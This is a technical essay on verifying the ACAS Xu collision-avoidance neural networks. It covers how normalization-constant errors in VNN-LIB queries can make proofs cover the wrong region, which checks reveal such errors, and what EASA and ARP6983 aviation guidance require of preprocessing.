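Version 1.0 did not specify which arithmetic an answer had to hold for. Each query now declares its networks, with a number format and a shape for every input and output. If the format is float32, for example, the answer should hold for 32-bit arithmetic. If the query's author writes real instead, the verifier may treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the author accepts that rounding could make the answer wrong.

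These types say nothing about units or preprocessing. For an ACAS Xu network with the input X declared as five float32 numbers, both of the following lines are valid:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0] 55947.691))
```

Specification writers can now choose their own variable names, such as normalized_state instead of X for the input. This would help human readers, but the type rules don't depend on what a name means.

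Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, and this could be more useful for normalization than the types. Roy and colleagues introduced the feature for tasks such as comparing a network with its retrained version. But if a developer exports the normalization code as a small ONNX file, a query could connect it to the main network:

```
(declare-network normalizer
  (declare-input P float32 [5])
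  (declare-output N float32 [5]))
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))

(assert (>= P[0] 55947.691))
(assert (== X[0] N[0]))
```

Four more equations would connect the other inputs. The bounds would then be in feet without anyone merging the two files, and the verifier would use the normalization file instead of constants copied into a specification. Verifiers don't have to support this, since the standard lets a tool accept only queries about a single network. The aircraft would also have to run the same normalization file rather than separate code meant to do the same thing.

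## Checking that the assumed normalization is the deployed one

The remedies so far all assume the normalization constants are correct, which a verifier can't check. The evidence has to come from running the deployed software or from its developers' records.

### A planted error in property 1

A reader could easily get the wrong constants from a published list. Sheikhi and Bak describe the permitted values of the ACAS Xu inputs as the ranges used for normalization in training, and list 0 to 60,760 feet for the distance. A reader could reasonably take the midpoint of each interval as the mean and its width as the range. For the distance, this gives 30,380 and 60,760 instead of 19,791.091 and 60,261, though the other inputs are unaffected.

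Property 1 covers intruders between 55,947.691 and 60,760 feet away. With the reconstructed constants, the query restricts X_0 to between 0.4208 and 0.5, but the correct bounds are 0.6 and 0.6799. In the running system, the mistaken bounds correspond to 45,149 to 49,922 feet, so the verifier checks none of the intended distances. It could plausibly prove the property anyway, because the intruder is still slow and far away. The table shows which checks would reveal the mistake in that case.

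| Check | Finds the planted error? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Run the ends of each interval through the deployed preprocessing | Yes | Output constants |
| Compare scores for known encounters | Almost certainly | Bounds that somebody typed by hand |
| Convert the bounds back with the deployed constants | Yes, if the reader compares them with the requirement | A requirement that was already wrong in feet |
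| Convert the bounds back with the author's constants | No | Wrong constants |
| Replay a counterexample | No, because a proof provides none | Any property that the verifier proves |
| Check that some input meets the condition | No | Shifted regions |
| Check that some encounter exceeds the output limit | No | Input errors |
| Break the property and read only the verdict | Probably not | Shifted regions with similar scores |
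| Break the property and replay the counterexample | Almost certainly | Errors copied into the replay code |

### Running the deployed preprocessing

The most direct check is to run the aircraft's own normalization code on the two ends of each physical interval. For property 1's distances, the code returns 0.6 and 0.6799, both outside the query's bounds. If the code normalizes each input separately and monotonically, two runs are enough, because when both ends fall within the query's bounds, every value between them does too. This remains true if the code clips inputs, but not if it wraps an angle at π, since wrapping isn't monotonic.

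A tester who can log the network's input vector can also recover the constants from two readings. A distance of 10,000 feet produces −0.1624781 and one of 50,000 feet produces 0.5013012. The range is therefore 40,000 / 0.6637793, or about 60,261, and the mean is 10,000 + 0.1624781 × 60,261, or about 19,791.09. A third reading would test whether the map is linear.

If a system exposes only its scores, the tester can send the same encounter, with distance in feet, through the running system and through the author's normalization followed by the network, then compare the scores. The planted error changes the distance input by 0.17 to 0.18 at every permitted distance, so the scores should differ unless they barely change with distance near that input. Comparing advisories would be a much weaker test, since both versions will probably recommend clear-of-conflict for an intruder ten miles away.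 The test values should also be far from the means, because a wrong range has little effect near them.

The ACAS Xu developers have a better source of known answers in the original lookup table. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* describes a workflow whose overall aim is to verify that the networks reproduce the table's predictions. The table existed before anyone chose normalization constants for the networks, so errors in those constants can't affect it. Outsiders can't use this check because the original table isn't public.

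### Reading the bounds in feet

Converting the query's bounds back with the deployed constants gives distances of 45,149 to 49,922 feet. Anyone who compares this range with the requirement will see the mismatch. An expert who checks only whether the numbers look sensible might accept them, because a slow intruder eight and a half miles away is an ordinary distant encounter. Experts are more likely to catch absurd errors, such as negative distances.

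Converting the bounds back with the property author's own constants returns exactly 55,947.691 feet. This check catches arithmetic and typing errors, but it can't reveal a wrong constant because the two conversions cancel. Replaying an encounter through the author's own copy of the preprocessing has the same weakness.

### Replaying counterexamples and forcing new ones

To test the normalization, the tester has to convert a counterexample to physical units and send it through the whole deployed pipeline. The VNN-COMP organizers replay counterexamples on the network file alone, which doesn't test the normalization.

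Suppose the verifier had found a violation at X_0 = 0.46. The author's constants convert this to about 58,330 feet, which the deployed preprocessing maps to 0.6395. The network then computes a different score from the one the verifier reported. The tester should compare the two scores, or better still the two network inputs, because the new score might also violate the property, and checking only for a violation would then miss the mismatch.

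A proved property provides no counterexample, but the tester can get one by lowering the limit until the property is false. The tester picks an encounter in the intended region, reads its clear-of-conflict score s from the running system, and reruns the query with a limit of s − 1 instead of 1500. The correct query must now fail. If the verifier reports a proof, the encounter is outside the checked region, the output scale is wrong, or the verifier or the network file has a fault. With the planted error, the verifier will probably still find a score above s − 1 somewhere in the wrong region, so the query fails as expected and the tester has to replay the counterexample to find the error.

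A sharper version of this test shrinks the region to that single encounter and uses the same translation script as the real property. The property must fail with a limit of s − 1 and hold with a limit of s + 1. For an intruder at 58,000 feet, the planted error makes the verifier evaluate the network at 0.4546 instead of 0.6341, so one of the two verdicts will be wrong unless the network's scores at those two inputs are within a point of each other. The test is quick because the region is a single point, and it checks the script, the network file and the verifier together.

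### Testing for vacuous properties

A property can't fail if no input satisfies its bounds. Deleting the output assertion from the query tests for this, because the verifier should then easily find an input within the bounds. If it reports UNSAT, the bounds contradict each other, for example because one is in feet and the other is normalized.

The other test keeps the output limit but widens the input region to all permitted encounters. If no encounter exceeds the limit, property 1's conditions on distance and speed make no difference, and the author should suspect that the limit is in the wrong units. Random sampling is a sensible first step, since finding one encounter above the limit ends the test, whereas proving that none exists could take a verifier a very long time.

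The planted error passes both tests, because its region isn't empty and its output limit is correct.

### Where the constants come from

The normalization constants are safest in a file that the training program writes and the deployed system reads. A .nnet header comes close to this, but someone who receives a network without its header has to look for the constants in code or in a paper.

Papers are a poor source for the deployed normalization. Sheikhi and Bak write that software scales each ACAS Xu input "to a range of [-1, 1]". A reader who took this to mean that the smallest permitted value maps to −1 and the largest to 1 would convert property 1's distance threshold to 0.84. Under the published constants, 0.84 corresponds to about 70,500 feet, well above the permitted range. The quoted description is true in the looser sense that the standard normalized values all lie between −1 and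 1.

The same paper prints a formula for the angle to the intruder, a step that comes before normalization:

θ = arctan((y_int − y_own) / (x_int − x_own + ρ)) − ψ_own

The arctangent in the printed formula is missing a factor of 2, so the computed angle to an intruder directly to the left of an aircraft flying along the x-axis is 45 degrees instead of 90. The simulation code that accompanies the paper may well be correct, but a reader who implemented the formula as printed would give the network the wrong angle even with the correct normalization constants. Running known positions through the preprocessing would reveal the error.

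Data files prevent copying errors but can still be mixed up. If a user of the antibiotic controller from Sirman and colleagues swapped the files of means and standard deviations, the types would still match. With an invented mean temperature of 38 °C and standard deviation of 1 °C, the intended range of 36.5 to 40 °C should become −1.5 to 2, but the swapped files would turn it into 0.934 to 1.026. A proof would then cover only temperatures from 38.93 to 39.03 °C, and the numbers in the query would not look strange.

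The specification checks some of its other parameters when it compiles, for example that the absorption rate is positive and differs from the elimination rate. A similar check could normalize one recorded patient's measurements and compare the result with the vector that the device logged for that patient. A match would show that the specification and the running system normalize the same way, at least for the values in that record.

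### Retraining with new statistics

Retraining can make a correct query wrong without anyone editing it. If developers retrain an ACAS Xu network on new encounters with a mean distance of 21,000 feet and keep the old normalization range, the bound X_0 ≥ 0.6 will mean a distance of at least 57,157 feet. A proof would then leave out a quarter of the distances that property 1 covers.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that a VNN-LIB file doesn't refer to a particular network, so the user must supply the right ONNX file. The old query therefore runs on the new network without an error. Vehicle's stored hash would show that the network had changed, but a user who then repeated the verification with the old normalization statistics would get a new result for the wrong region.

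The remedy is to keep the thresholds in feet and regenerate the network bounds after every training run. The network, its constants and the generated queries should share one version record, so that nobody can replace one without the others. Aviation developers already need something similar. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes configuration management that ties each delivered model to a known training setup and dataset.

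### How much training and deployment can differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, list "deployment divergence" among the obstacles to certifying machine learning. Developers train a network with powerful offline tools and then run it on limited hardware in the aircraft, often in a different programming language. These differences can cause subtle discrepancies unless developers control them strictly. The paper doesn't estimate how often these discrepancies occur.

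Two measurements cited in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* give some idea of the size of such effects. Pham and colleagues repeated the same training run on different platforms and saw accuracy differ by 2.9%. Cidon and colleagues found a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

This evidence is about machine-learning pipelines in general. Neither figure isolates normalization, measures how many systems contain a mistake, or concerns a verified property. The 6% figure suggests that the steps around a network can matter about as much as the network, so it would be unwise to assume that two implementations of the same preprocessing agree.

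### Simulating whole encounters

Comparing the property with the running system doesn't reveal the error if both use the same wrong constants. Suppose that the aircraft's software also subtracts 30,380 and divides by 60,760, but the network was trained on inputs normalized with the published constants. The query's bounds then match the software exactly, and a proof of property 1 holds for the running system. But the network would respond to an intruder at 20,000 feet as it learned to respond to one at about 9,500 feet. For any intruder closer than about 10,400 feet, the normalized distance would be lower than the published constants give for any permitted distance.

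A simulation can expose this error because it follows the consequences of each advisory. In Sheikhi and Bak's benchmark, software computes the distance and angles from the positions of the two aircraft, rescales them and runs the network once per second. The ownship follows the advisory for the next second, and the software then computes the next inputs from the new positions. A query about the network alone includes neither the positions nor the rescaling. The benchmark defines a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. If a scaling error makes the ownship turn too late or in the wrong direction, the number of collisions can rise.

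Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations for each of eight cases, starting with the aircraft at least 60,760 feet apart. The column heading gives the results as percentages, but the caption gives them as collisions per million runs. The percentages must be right, since a million runs can't produce 0.2333 collisions, while 0.2333% of a million is 2,333. On this reading, with both aircraft at the same altitude, there were 8 collisions when the intruder's position, its heading and both speeds were random, and 5,963 when only the speeds were random.

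The case with more collisions would be the better test for scaling errors. A count of 8 varies by chance by about 3 from one run to the next, so a rise to 12 would mean little. A count of 5,963 varies by only about 80, so a 10% rise, or almost 600 more collisions, would be noticeable. Sheikhi and Bak didn't try wrong constants, so we don't know how much any particular error would change these counts. A small error, such as dividing the ownship's speed by 1,200 instead of 1,100, might not change them noticeably.

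Collision counts also can't reveal an error that exists only in the property, because the simulated aircraft behave correctly. The simulation's logs can reveal it if a program checks, at every step that meets property 1's conditions in feet and feet per second, whether the network's input lies in the query's region. With the planted error, every logged distance input would be at least 0.6, while the region ends at 0.5. In the fully random case, about one run in 400 has suitable speeds, so a million runs should provide plenty of examples.

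MathWorks follows a similar sequence for ACAS Xu. It verifies the 45 networks, then puts them into a Simulink model and tests the complete system in simulated scenarios. These tests are evidence about the aircraft only if the model uses the preprocessing code that the aircraft will run.

### What aviation guidance requires

Draft aviation guidance requires developers to specify and control preprocessing. The most detailed public text is Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Its objective DA-05 requires applicants to capture the requirements on data "to be pre-processed and engineered for the inference model", both "in development and for the operations". The inference model is the trained network as it runs in service, so the objective covers preprocessing both during development and after deployment, where a mismatch could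 arise. Objective DA-07 then requires applicants to validate those requirements.

Other objectives cover the data itself. DM-03 requires applicants to define their data preparation, and the paper lists normalization as a main step in that preparation. The suggested methods for DM-04, which covers documenting preprocessing, include "harmonising units for timestamp information, distances and temperatures". DA-04 calls for traceability from the data's origin through the whole pipeline.

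EASA notes that some requirements from this process may not trace back to any higher-level requirement, and wants applicants to pass these to the safety assessment. Normalization constants fit that description, because a mean of 19,791.091 feet can't be derived from any rule about keeping aircraft apart.

None of these objectives explicitly covers converting a formal property into network inputs. They would still help, since an applicant who records the constants under DA-05 can check a query against a validated reference. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another relevant objective, LM-06, which requires developers to document any change between the training and inference environments and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. They also report that formal analysis of neural networks is being explored as one means of compliance.

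The concept paper is not yet binding. According to a conference paper by EASA (2026), Issue 02 dates from March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA proposed its first formal specifications in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

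SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft of an industry standard, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with "the ML data processing required for their execution". Developers must treat the constituent "as a single entity for assurance purposes". Under that definition, the normalization code belongs to the same unit as the network, so a proof about the network alone is evidence about only part of the unit.

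The first edition will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled data and don't change in service, and it will exclude the two most safety-critical assurance levels. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's EUROCAE page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.
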